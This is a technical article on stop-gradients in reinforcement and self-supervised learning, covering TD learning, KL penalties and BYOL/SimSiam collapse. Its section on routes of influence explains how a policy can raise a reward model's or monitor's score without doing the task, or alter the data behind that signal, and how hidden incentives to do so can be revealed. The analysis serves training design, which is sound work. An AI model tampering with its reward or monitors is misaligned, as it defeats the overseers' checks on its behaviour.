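# Which signals a trained policy should be allowed to influence through gradients

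## How a signal reaches a policy's parameters, and what a stop-gradient cuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a program runs the network on some inputs and computes a single number that measures how well it did. Practitioners call this number a loss if training lowers it and an objective, or score, if training raises it. The program computes the gradient, which lists how sensitive that number is to a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the number. Training repeats this process many times.

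Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions. This model is called a policy, and it turns inputs into actions or, in a language model, into text. The policy receives a reward, a number that scores what it did. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Rewards can arrive late or be hard to collect, so designers add learned substitutes. A critic is trained to estimate how much future reward will follow from a state or action. A reward model is trained to score outputs in place of a human or a fixed rule. A monitor checks the policy's outputs or internals and flags unwanted behaviour, and designers can include its result in the score as well.

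A signal is any quantity that enters the training update, and many signals depend on the policy. A critic may share parameters with the policy, a reward model grades text that the policy wrote, and a monitor may read activations that the policy's parameters produce. So the score can rise because the policy does the task better, or because the policy has changed the signal without doing the task better. Training can favour either outcome, depending partly on whether gradients can pass through the signal to the policy's parameters, a choice that often takes one line of code.

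### The term that disappears

Write θ for the parameters and s(θ) for a signal that depends on them. The objective is then

J(θ) = g(θ, s(θ)),

where θ appears once directly and once inside the signal. The chain rule gives the total derivative:

dJ/dθ = ∂g/∂θ + (∂g/∂s) · (ds/dθ).

The term ∂g/∂θ measures how the score changes when the parameters change and the signal stays fixed. The product that follows it measures how the score changes because the parameters change the signal. A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant when taking derivatives. Applying one to s(θ), also called detaching the signal, removes the product from the gradient without changing the value of J. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a numerical computing library, a program for x² outputs 9 at x = 3 and has gradient 6. With a stop-gradient around x, it still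 outputs 9, but the gradient is 0.

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define this deletion using two copies of the parameters, θ₁ for every occurrence outside a stop-gradient and θ₂ for every occurrence inside one. They differentiate with respect to θ₁ only, then set both copies equal to θ. When the stopped part is a target that the model's prediction has to match, the update is a semi-gradient, which differentiates the prediction but not the target, although both depend on the same parameters.

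The stop-gradient operator is a software convention, not a mathematical function. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson point out that a function that returns its input unchanged has slope one, so no function can do that and have slope zero everywhere. They add that the chain rule still works on expressions containing the operator. In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) deal with this by using two kinds of equality. An arrow means "evaluates to", and an equals sign means that all the gradients agree too, so a stopped x evaluates to x but does not equal it. *ADEV* (2022), which describes a programming language with provably correct derivatives, excludes the operator because no derivative rule for it would satisfy the proof.

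Programmers can use the same gap to add a gradient where none exists. The expression x minus a stopped x always evaluates to zero, but the software gives it a slope of one. The JAX tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* uses this trick to give rounding, whose true slope is zero almost everywhere, a usable slope of one. The tutorial also mentions stopping a loss from reaching some of a network's parameters while it trains the others, which is the basic idea behind gradient routing.

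Automatic differentiation can return inconsistent slopes even without stop-gradients. In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) wrote the function max(0, t) in two equivalent ways, and TensorFlow returned a slope of 0 at t = 0 for one and 1 for the other. Such discrepancies occur only at kinks, and the paper proves that ordinary randomly initialised training avoids the false stationary points they create. A stop-gradient, by contrast, deliberately changes the computed slope wherever the signal would have contributed to it.

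One consequence is that the update may no longer be the gradient of anything. Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, give a two-parameter example, with sg for stop-gradient and ε a small positive number:

f(w) = w₁ · sg(w₂) − (ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

The software returns (w₂ − εw₁, −εw₂). In a true gradient, the rate at which the first component changes with w₂ must equal the rate at which the second changes with w₁. Here the rates are 1 and 0, so the updates are not the gradient of any function. When both parameters learn at the same rate, w₂ still shrinks to zero and w₁ follows. But when Balduzzi and colleagues cut the learning rate of w₂ to an eighth and added a little noise, w₁ did not stay near zero. Rescaling the learning rates this way is harmless for an ordinary objective. Shen and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which the updates cycle indefinitely.

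A stop-gradient can make an objective correct. Shen and colleagues prove this for MeanFlow, a method for training generative models that turn noise into a picture in very few steps. They show that the true solution is the only stationary point, where the updates are zero, with the stop-gradient, and is not a stationary point without it. Their more general result covers models that regress onto a target built from the model itself, provided that the model appears only once outside the stop-gradient and the target has a suitably simple form. The stationary points are then exactly those where the model equals its own target. The designer still has to check whether there is only one such point and whether it is the intended solution.

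### Gradients for a random output

All this assumes that every step from θ to the score is differentiable. Many policies include a sampling step that isn't. A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one. Let x be the sampled output, p(x; θ) its probability under the current parameters, and f(x) its score. Training requires the gradient of the average score, E[f(x)]. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to estimate it.

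The pathwise gradient rewrites the sample as a differentiable function of θ and some noise that does not depend on θ. A draw from a bell curve centred on θ with width σ, for instance, is x = θ + σε, where ε now stands for standard bell-curve noise. The derivative then runs through the score itself:

∇E[f(x)] = E[f′(x) · ∂x/∂θ].

It requires the slope of f. If f is a step function, such as pass or fail, the formula breaks down.

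The score-function gradient leaves f alone and differentiates the probability:

∇E[f(x)] = E[f(x) · ∇log p(x; θ)].

The average of f is the sum of p(x; θ)f(x) over all outputs x. Only p depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of f(x)∇p(x; θ). Since ∇p = p∇log p, this equals the average of f(x)∇log p(x; θ), which can be estimated from samples. (The name comes from statistics, where ∇log p is called "the score"; this is unrelated to the score a policy earns.) In practice, the update raises the probability of sampled outputs that scored well relative to the others. It uses only the value of f, not its gradient, so f can be a human's rating or a program's pass/fail result, and x can be discrete, such as a word. The gradient estimate is usually noisier than one computed by differentiating through f.

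*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) shows that ∇log p averages to zero over the policy's own samples. This is because probabilities always sum to one, so raising some means lowering others. Subtracting a constant from every score therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

A score can also depend on θ directly as well as through the sample. Schulman and colleagues give the gradient for that case, and it has both parts:

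∇E[f(x, θ)] = E[∇f(x, θ) + f(x, θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)],

where ∇f holds the sample x fixed. A stop-gradient around f deletes ∇f(x, θ). It does nothing to the other part, where f was only ever a number.

### One example, three kinds of training

Suppose a policy outputs a number x. The task term is −(x − 1)², which is largest at x = 1. A signal adds 2x, which increases with x.

If a policy sets x directly and training differentiates the total, the slope is −2(x − 1) + 2, which is zero at x = 2. If the signal is detached, the slope is −2(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1. Both versions report the same total at any given x, but they converge to different values of x. The detached version converges to the task's optimum, where the total is 2, while the other version reaches a total of 3.

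Now suppose the policy samples x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, and training uses the total as a numerical reward. With θ = 1 and σ = 1, the draws x = 0 and x = 2 have totals of −1 and 3. The gradient of log p with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², which is −1 for the first draw and +1 for the second. Multiplying each gradient by its total gives updates of +1 and +3, which average +2, so θ increases. For any θ, the average update over all draws is 4 − 2θ, which is zero at θ = 2.

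Detaching the signal leaves the totals at −1 and 3. A stop-gradient removes slopes but keeps values the same, and this calculation never used the slope of 2x.

| How training uses the total | Signal attached | Signal detached |
|---|---|---|
| x set directly, total differentiated | x = 2 | x = 1 |
| x sampled, pathwise gradient | θ = 2 | θ = 1 |
| x sampled, score-function gradient | θ = 2 | θ = 2 |

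Whether detaching a signal works depends on whether the update uses the signal's slope or its value. The pathwise gradient uses the slope, so detaching works there even though x is random.

To get θ = 1 from the score-function gradient, the designer has to change the number itself. One way is to leave out 2x. The two draws then score −1 each, their updates cancel, and θ stays at 1. Another way is to compute the signal from an independent draw x′. The term 2x′ still varies, but it is independent of the x whose probability the update adjusts. Because ∇log p averages to zero, the signal's contribution does too. Decoupled approval, a method for training on human feedback, relies on this fact.

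### A penalty that exerted no pull

This confusion has occurred in language-model training. Developers often keep a policy close to a reference model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference's. For a sampled text y, a simple estimate of the divergence is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the policy and π_ref the reference. The mistake is to put this estimate into the loss and let the software differentiate it.

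Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show why this fails. The derivative of the estimate is ∇log π(y), which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference. Differentiating the loss gives only the pathwise part of the gradient, but for this estimate the whole gradient is in the score-function part. In their small tests, where a policy chose among 100 options, the divergence rose under an update meant to reduce it. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the same mistake gave the worst trade-off between reward and drift at every penalty weight they tried.

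A more popular estimate adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to reduce noise. Differentiating this estimate does pull the policy towards the reference, but only through the added term, and it minimises the divergence in the opposite direction. This made little difference while the policy stayed near the reference. But when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the popular estimate made little progress in reducing the intended divergence, while the correct gradient lowered it. They name TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, among those that such mistakes might affect.

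One correct loss for lowering log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is sg(log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) · log π(y), which has a stop-gradient around that same log-ratio. Detaching a signal in code therefore doesn't guarantee that training puts no pressure on the policy to change it. If the detached signal multiplies a log-probability, the stop-gradient doesn't reduce that pressure.

### Three routes of influence

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) says that a learner has an incentive to behave in some way when doing so can increase its performance. Causal influence diagrams provide a formal test for this informal notion. The incentive depends on the score that training optimises, not on the gradient. In the example above, x = 2 earns a total of 3 and x = 1 earns 2, so the incentive to inflate the signal exists whether or not the signal is detached. Krueger and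 colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed when the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. Detaching the signal hides the incentive under a pathwise gradient, but switching to a score-function gradient reveals it, even with the same total and the same stop-gradient.

A policy's influence on a signal can affect training by three routes, and a stop-gradient blocks only the one through derivatives, the term (∂g/∂s)(ds/dθ). This route requires a differentiable connection from the parameters θ to the signal s, as when training backpropagates through a reward model or through a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations.

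Influence through sampling and selection needs no such connection. The policy samples outputs, the signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Selection can also act on whole learners through an outer loop, which is any process that selects or tunes learners by their results, such as a search over learning rates and other training settings. If a search can choose whether to detach 2x and ranks the trained policies by their totals, it will pick the attached version, which totals 3 rather than 2. This undoes the designer's stop-gradient without differentiating the signal. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about systems whose predictions can influence the events they predict, arguing that a search that judges learning algorithms by accumulated loss would favour those that optimise without the stop-gradient.

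The remaining route is through the data or machinery that produces the signal. Suppose the 2 in 2x is a setting stored in a file, or the output of a reward model that developers keep retraining on new ratings. If the policy's actions raise it to 4, the total at x = 1 rises from 2 to 4 even though x hasn't changed. A stop-gradient around the signal doesn't prevent this, because it blocks derivatives inside one computation and the change happened outside it, in the file or the ratings.

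Training then reinforces the behaviour that raised the setting only if later scores count in that behaviour's favour. This happens if the policy's reward includes those later scores, or if an outer loop compares results after the change. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a recommender system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. A learning rule that ignores how recommendations change the audience can hide the incentive to drive users away, but an outer loop that compares recommenders over a longer period can reveal it again. They also note that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, so a recommender may change its users even when training gives it no incentive to do so.

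## Value estimates used as their own training targets

The simplest way to train a critic is to run the policy to the end of an episode, add up the rewards that followed each state, and move the critic's estimate for that state towards the sum. The sum does not depend on the critic's parameters, so this is ordinary regression with an ordinary gradient. But the critic learns nothing until the episode ends, and randomness in every later step affects each sum.

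Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results for an alternative, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains each prediction on the one that follows it. Suppose that on Thursday a forecaster predicts a 50% chance of rain for Saturday, and on Friday raises it to 80%. TD learning moves the Thursday forecast towards 80% without waiting for Saturday. The target is another output of the forecaster being trained, so the designer has to decide whether the gradient may pass through it.

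### The update, with and without the target's gradient

The value of a state s is the average of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the rewards that follow it, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Everything after the first reward is γ times the same sum starting from the next state, s′. True values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)].

TD learning turns this equation into a training rule. Let V(s; w) be the critic's estimate, with parameters w. After one step from s to s′ with reward r, the target is r + γV(s′; w), and the TD error is

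δ = r + γV(s′; w) − V(s; w).

Using an estimate inside the target is known as bootstrapping. The natural loss is ½δ². With a stop-gradient on the target, a step of size α down this loss is the semi-gradient update:

w ← w + αδ∇V(s; w).

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed differentiating the target as well, which gives the residual gradient:

w ← w + αδ[∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)].

Suppose δ is positive, so the estimate at s is lower than its target. The semi-gradient and the residual gradient both raise V(s), but the residual gradient also lowers V(s′). Both changes shrink the error, but the estimate at s′ is one step closer to the rewards and usually based on better information, so lowering it to match the estimate at s can make it worse.

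### The A-split example

A textbook example, the A-split, shows how much worse the result can be. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. With γ = 1, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The critic stores a separate number for each state (a, b and c), so it can represent these values exactly.

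The average squared TD error over an episode is

½(b − a)² + ½(c − a)² + ½(1 − b)² + ½c².

Setting the three derivatives to zero gives b = (1 + a)/2, c = a/2 and a = (b + c)/2, so a = 1/2, b = 3/4 and c = 1/4. Every TD error is then ±1/4, and the total loss is 1/8. The true values have no error on the second step but an error of ±1/2 on the first, for a total loss of 1/4. The full gradient therefore halves the critic's loss by moving it away from the true values. A policy trained through this critic would receive only half of the real advantage of reaching B.

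Semi-gradient TD finds the true values. Its update for b uses only the reward that follows B, so b goes to 1. Likewise, c goes to 0, and a settles at their average. Under the full gradient, the rewards still pull b towards 1 and c towards 0, which limits the damage. When a network's targets depend on nothing outside it, moving the targets towards the predictions can end in collapse.

### Averaging before squaring

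The loss in the A-split penalises chance. For any state,

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

At A, the true values give a TD error with mean zero and variance 1/4. No estimate for A can remove this variance because the next state is random, but the full gradient can shrink it by moving b and c closer together. The obvious fix is to minimise only (E[δ])², the squared Bellman error, which is zero at the true values.

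The gradient of (E[δ])² is 2E[δ]E[∇δ], a product of two averages over the next state. Multiplying δ and ∇δ from the same step does not estimate that product. For example, when the value estimates are all correct, δ is +1/2 if the episode goes to B and −1/2 if it goes to C, and the derivative of δ with respect to b is 1 for B and 0 for C. With one draw of the next state, the product averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so training lowers b even though it was already correct. With two independent draws, one for each factor, the product averages 0 × 1/2 = 0, so b does not change on average.

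This is the double-sampling problem. A simulator can return to a state and draw a second sample, but a robot, for example, cannot. The problem disappears in deterministic environments, where a second sample would match the first, and *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) credits Saleh and Jiang with a method based on that fact. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid the problem in language models by minimising one residual over a whole generated answer, which requires only one sampled answer per prompt and no separate critic.

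Even perfect double sampling leaves a deeper problem, which shows up in a variant called the A-presplit. Episodes start in A1 or A2 with equal chance. A1 always leads to B and A2 always leads to C, but both look the same to the critic, so it must give them the same value, a. Nothing after the start is random, so a second sample of the next state would match the first. With a = 1/2, b = 1 and c = 0, the Bellman error is +1/2 at A1 and −1/2 at A2. The squared Bellman error is the same function of a, b and c as the loss in the A-split, so its minimum is again at b = 3/4 and c = 1/4.

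| Training method | A-split: B, C | A-presplit: B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-gradient TD | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Residual gradient, one draw | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| Residual gradient, two draws | 1, 0 | 3/4, 1/4 |

A critic that receives only these features and rewards gets identical data from the two environments, but the squared Bellman error reaches its minimum at a different point in each. No algorithm can therefore find that minimum from the data, however much it collects. In earlier experiments described in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, the Bellman error was also a poor proxy for a policy's performance unless the training data matched the states that the best policy visits.

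### What the stop-gradient costs

Semi-gradient TD gets both examples right, but it is not gradient descent on any function. In the A-split, its average updates per episode are (b + c)/2 − a for a, (1 − b)/2 for b and −c/2 for c. The update for a changes with b at a rate of 1/2, while the update for b does not depend on a, so the updates cannot be a gradient, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' example. Barnard made the general point in 1993, and *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) adds that the lack of a clear objective made TD hard to extend.

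In the A-split this does no harm, because b and c settle independently of a. Problems arise when states share parameters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states and one parameter θ. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero and γ = 0.99. The critic estimates θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2, so θ = 0 makes both estimates exactly right.

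If θ starts above zero, the TD error at state 1 is 0.99 × 2θ − θ = 0.98θ, so the semi-gradient update raises θ. This also raises the target, 1.98θ, by almost twice as much. At state 2, the TD error is −0.02θ and the slope of the estimate is 2, so the update lowers θ, but only by 0.04θ times the step size. If training visits the two states equally often, θ grows on average by 0.47θ times the step size per update. With a step size of 0.1, it becomes about a hundred times larger in 100 updates. θ grows on average whenever more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1.

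The residual gradient avoids this divergence. At state 1, it multiplies the error 0.98θ by 1 − 1.98 = −0.98, so θ shrinks. The stop-gradient deletes the term that would have prevented the divergence here, which is the same term that made the value estimates for B and C wrong in the A-split.

A policy run in this environment would leave state 1 once and stay in state 2, where the updates shrink θ. Divergence requires off-policy training, which means training on states in different proportions than the evaluated policy would produce. Baird built a fuller example with seven states and eight parameters. The policy that collects the data usually jumps to one of six states at random, while the evaluated policy always goes to the seventh. All rewards are zero and the critic can represent the true values exactly, yet semi-gradient TD diverges at every positive step size. Sampling noise is not the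 cause, because the method diverges even when exact averages replace the random samples.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (estimating many states' values with shared parameters) the deadly triad. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that without off-policy data, semi-gradient TD converges for linear critics, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. They also proved that the resulting mean squared error in value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any choice of weights could achieve. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 100, so the bound is loose. If the critic can represent the true values exactly, though, the smallest error is zero and TD finds them. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and the same work includes a contrived nonlinear critic that diverges even with on-policy data.

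TD(λ) methods mix short and long targets. At λ = 1, the target is the full observed sum of rewards, so it contains no value estimate to detach. Fairbank and Alonso point out that TD(λ) is true gradient descent only in this case, where there is no bootstrapping. They also prove that even TD(1) can diverge when the policy always takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's estimates then determine which actions, and therefore which rewards, enter its own training data, and a stop-gradient on the target doesn't prevent this.

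### Holding the target still

A stop-gradient blocks gradients from flowing through the target, but the target still moves when the shared parameters change. In the two-state example, that movement caused the divergence. Target networks reduce the movement by computing the target from an older copy of the parameters.

They became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games by estimating Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its target as

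y = r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

where the maximum is over next actions a′, d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise, and θ⁻ is the older copy. The target assumes the best next action while the data come from an exploring policy, so DQN has all three ingredients of the deadly triad. Every fixed number of steps, the program copies the current parameters into θ⁻. Other algorithms move θ⁻ a small fraction of the way towards the current parameters at every step. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the benefit to breaking the link by which one update shifts the prediction and its target together.

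Between copies, the critic fits fixed targets by regression, which is stable, but the sequence of regressions may not be stable. In the two-state example with equal visits, the targets for both states are 1.98θ⁻, and the best fit to them is θ = 1.188θ⁻, so each copy enlarges the parameter by about 19%. If the program copies every 100 updates, the growth is far slower than hundredfold, but the parameter still diverges, and the 4% threshold does not change. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) observes that target networks have strong empirical support, but the usual theory does not fully explain their stabilising effect.

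The delay also slows learning, and a target that never changed would stop it altogether. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) measured the trade-off in small problems with a separate estimate for each state and action. Learning sometimes failed entirely when the intervals between copies were short. With medium intervals it was fast but then stopped improving, and with long ones it was slow but succeeded. The paper proves that lengthening the interval geometrically during training reduces the number of samples needed for a given accuracy.

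### TD without a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed the target network and changed the critic instead. They start from a condition under which the average update always points towards a solution, and split it into an off-policy part and a nonlinear part. With a single parameter, the off-policy part is

γE[∇Q(x′)∇Q(x)] − E[(∇Q(x))²],

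where x is a state and action and x′ the pair that follows. Stability requires it to be negative. For the two-state example, with V in place of Q, it is 2.97 − 2.5 = 0.47, the growth rate found above. It is positive because the estimate is steeper at the next state than at the current one. If both states had features of the same size, it would be negative.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network to a standard size, limits this mismatch. Gallici and colleagues prove that it bounds the off-policy part whatever the data distribution, and that the nonlinear part vanishes as the layer gets wider. A penalty on large weights removes the remainder. With both in place, semi-gradient TD converges on off-policy data for a wide enough network with one normalised hidden layer. Used alone, the penalty would have to be strong enough to pull the solution towards zero.

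On Baird's counterexample, the combination stabilised training, and most of the effect came from layer normalisation. Gallici and colleagues built PQN, a Q-learning algorithm that runs many copies of the environment in parallel and uses neither a target network nor a large store of old data. On a ten-game Atari benchmark, it scored higher than PPO, a widely used policy-training algorithm, and trained in 1 hour, compared with 2.5 hours for PPO. On the full set of 57 games, it reached the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate extension of DQN, up to 50 times faster. In Craftax, a game with a long series of tasks, it achieved 16% of the maximum score, compared with 15.3% for PPO. PQN did worst on Atari games that need extensive exploration.

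Outside Baird's example, layer normalisation was enough without the weight penalty, so the experiments go further than the theorem. PQN also keeps the stop-gradient, so it still treats the target as a constant, but it shows that a critic can often do without a delayed target. *QF3* (2026) lists removing target networks, through a form of batch normalisation, among the methods recent systems use to make Q-learning stable at scale.

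### Letting part of the gradient back in

Gradient-TD methods return to differentiating the target while avoiding the error in the A-split. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, derive them from the identity

x² = max over h of (2xh − h²),

where the maximum occurs at h = x. Put E[δ] in place of x. The average TD error now appears once instead of being squared, so one draw of the next state is enough. A second network, h(s), learns to predict the TD error at each state, and the critic's update becomes

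w ← w + αh(s)[∇V(s; w) − γ∇V(s′; w)].

This method is the residual gradient with h(s) in place of δ. In the A-split at the true values, the errors at A average to zero, so h(A) = 0 and the update doesn't change b or c. In the A-presplit, h receives the same features for A1 and A2, so it outputs zero for both. The true values stay unchanged in both examples because Bellman errors that h cannot represent don't affect the update.

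A variant called TDC uses δ for the prediction and h for the target:

w ← w + α[δ∇V(s; w) − γh(s)∇V(s′; w)].

The first term is semi-gradient TD, and the second is a correction that includes the target's gradient. Another variant, TDRC, adds a penalty of strength β that pulls h towards zero. At β = 0 it is TDC, and as β grows the correction shrinks until only semi-gradient TD remains. The designer can use β to choose how much of the target's gradient to include.

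On Baird's counterexample, *R-GTD* (2026) compared several gradient-TD methods over 30 runs. Their average final distances from the solution ranged from 0.73 to 1.58, where semi-gradient TD would have diverged. Elelimy and colleagues tested gradient TD in deep networks. They replaced PPO's critic update with TDRC and ran both versions on four simulated robots, with 30 random seeds each. The TDRC version clearly did better on two robots and about the same on the other two, and it ran just as fast. However, they had tuned its settings and left PPO at its usual defaults. Their second experiment, on five small Atari-like games, is more convincing because they tuned both methods in the same way. The TDRC version of Q-learning beat ordinary semi-gradient Q-learning in every game.

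According to Elelimy and colleagues, there is still no proof that TDC converges with nonlinear critics. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) extends TDC to a two-layer network and reports no known earlier convergence analysis for that case. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) tested a new optimiser with both semi-gradient and gradient-TD methods. The resulting algorithms, which learn from each observation as it arrives, matched or beat PPO in most of the robot environments. That result mainly concerns the optimiser. Elelimy and White note that most deep reinforcement learning, including DQN and PPO, still uses semi-gradient updates.

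Most practitioners therefore use the stop-gradient, which prevents training from reducing the error between two estimates by moving the later one towards the earlier one. They lose the assurance that comes with descending a fixed loss, so they rely on target networks, normalisation and testing to keep the critic stable.

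## Representations trained to predict other representations

A critic's target includes a reward, which the critic's update cannot change. Some methods for learning from unlabelled data use targets with no such fixed part. They train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The target is another representation from the same network or a recent copy of it. Training can then make the target easy to predict by making every representation the same, a failure called collapse.

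### BYOL and SimSiam

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced a method of this kind called BYOL. One training step works as follows:

1. The program makes two views of an image by randomly cropping, flipping, recolouring and blurring it.
2. An online encoder with parameters θ turns the first view into a representation. A small extra network, the predictor, uses it to guess the representation of the second view.
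3. A target encoder of the same design, with parameters ξ, produces the actual representation of the second view.
4. The program scales the guess and the target to length one and takes the squared distance between them as the loss.
5. The gradient updates the online encoder and the predictor but not ξ. The target encoder then moves slightly towards the online one: ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ close to 1.

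The program also repeats the calculation with the views swapped. After training, the designer keeps only the online encoder.

Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the separate target encoder and called the result SimSiam. A single encoder f processes both views, giving z₁ and z₂, and h is the predictor. Let D be the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two vectors point the same way. The loss is

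½D(h(z₁), sg(z₂)) + ½D(h(z₂), sg(z₁)).

The lowest possible loss is −1. An encoder that ignores the image and always outputs the same vector reaches it if the predictor passes that vector on unchanged. Every prediction is then perfect, but the representation contains no information about the image. This solution minimises the loss with or without the stop-gradients.

### What the ablations found

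Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The loss quickly reached −1, and the outputs no longer varied from image to image.

This comparison made the stop-gradient famous, but removing the predictor h and keeping the stop-gradient also gave 0.1%. Without h, the first half of the loss supplies the gradient through z₁ and the second half supplies the gradient through z₂. Their sum is half the full gradient of D(z₁, z₂), so the stop-gradients change only its scale. A version that used only one half of the loss also failed without a predictor, so the symmetry does not fully explain the failure.

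Grill and colleagues had already found that a stop-gradient could fail even with a predictor. The table combines both sets of ablations, but the training lengths differed, so the accuracies are comparable only within each method.

| Method | Target | Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Slowly averaged copy | Trained | 72.5% |
| BYOL | Slowly averaged copy | None | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Current encoder, stopped | Trained | 0.3% |
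| BYOL | Current encoder, stopped | Trained at a higher learning rate | 66.5% |
| BYOL | Random encoder, never updated | Trained | 18.8% |
| SimSiam | Current encoder, stopped | Trained | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | Current encoder, stopped | None | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Current encoder, not stopped | Trained | 0.1% |

A fixed random encoder is the safest target because training cannot influence it. An encoder trained to predict it reached only 18.8% accuracy, though this is far better than the random encoder's own 1.4%. BYOL improves on this by updating the target to follow the encoder being trained, which brings back the risk of collapse.

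Grill and colleagues suggested why training usually avoids collapse. With the best possible predictor, the loss is the variance that remains in the target once the online representation is known. Discarding information from the online representation cannot reduce this variance. Making the target constant would reduce it, but the gradient doesn't reach the target. They presented this as a hypothesis. Chen and He wrote that their account of SimSiam did not explain why the method avoids collapse.

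### A network with one weight

In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) studied linear networks, which are simple enough to solve. Under their simplifying assumptions, the problem separates into independent problems of the same form, each with one encoder weight w and one predictor weight p.

Let the input have mean zero and variance 1, and let each view add independent noise of variance σ². The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The loss is half the squared difference between the prediction pwx₁ and the target wx₂. For very small training steps, w changes at the rate

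dw/dt = wp[1 − (1 + σ²)p]

with a stop-gradient on the target, and

dw/dt = −w[(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²)]

without one. The second bracket is always at least σ², so w shrinks to zero whatever the predictor does. At w = 0 the encoder gives the same output for every input. Tian and colleagues prove a matrix version of this result.

With the stop-gradient, the outcome depends on p. The best predictor is p = 1/(1 + σ²), which shrinks its input to allow for the noise. At that value the bracket is zero, so w does not change. The table gives dw/dt for σ² = 0.25, where the best p is 0.8.

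| Predictor | Target stopped | Target not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 1) | −0.25w | −0.50w |
| Best (p = 0.8) | 0 | −0.45w |
| Noisy (p averages 0.8, standard deviation 0.2) | −0.05w | −0.50w |

Without a predictor, the stop-gradient only halves the speed of collapse, which matches the SimSiam result. A noisy predictor causes slow collapse even if it is right on average. w shrinks when p is too high and grows when p is too low, but the update is proportional to p, so the shrinking steps are larger.

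### The conservation result

Tang, Guo and colleagues prove in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the same protection exists for representations with many dimensions. In their setting, an encoder represents an environment's current state, and a predictor estimates the representation of the next state.

Let Φ be a table with k columns in which each row is the representation of one state. The predictor is a k × k matrix P. When state x leads to state y, the prediction is row x of ΦP and the target is row y of Φ. The loss L is the average squared distance between them.

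Write G for the gradient of L with respect to the entries of ΦP, with the targets held fixed. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to P is ΦᵀG. If P is optimal at every moment, this must be zero:

ΦᵀG = 0.

With a stop-gradient on the target, Φ affects the loss only through ΦP, so gradient descent in very small steps gives

dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.

Multiplying by Φᵀ gives

Φᵀ dΦ/dt = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0.

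The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this product plus its transpose, so ΦᵀΦ never changes.

The entries of ΦᵀΦ are the squared lengths of the columns of Φ and the inner products between them. Training leaves these entries unchanged, so it can rotate the columns but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them. In a collapsed table all rows are equal, so every column is a multiple of the all-ones column. Φ therefore cannot collapse if it starts with two columns that are not multiples of each other.

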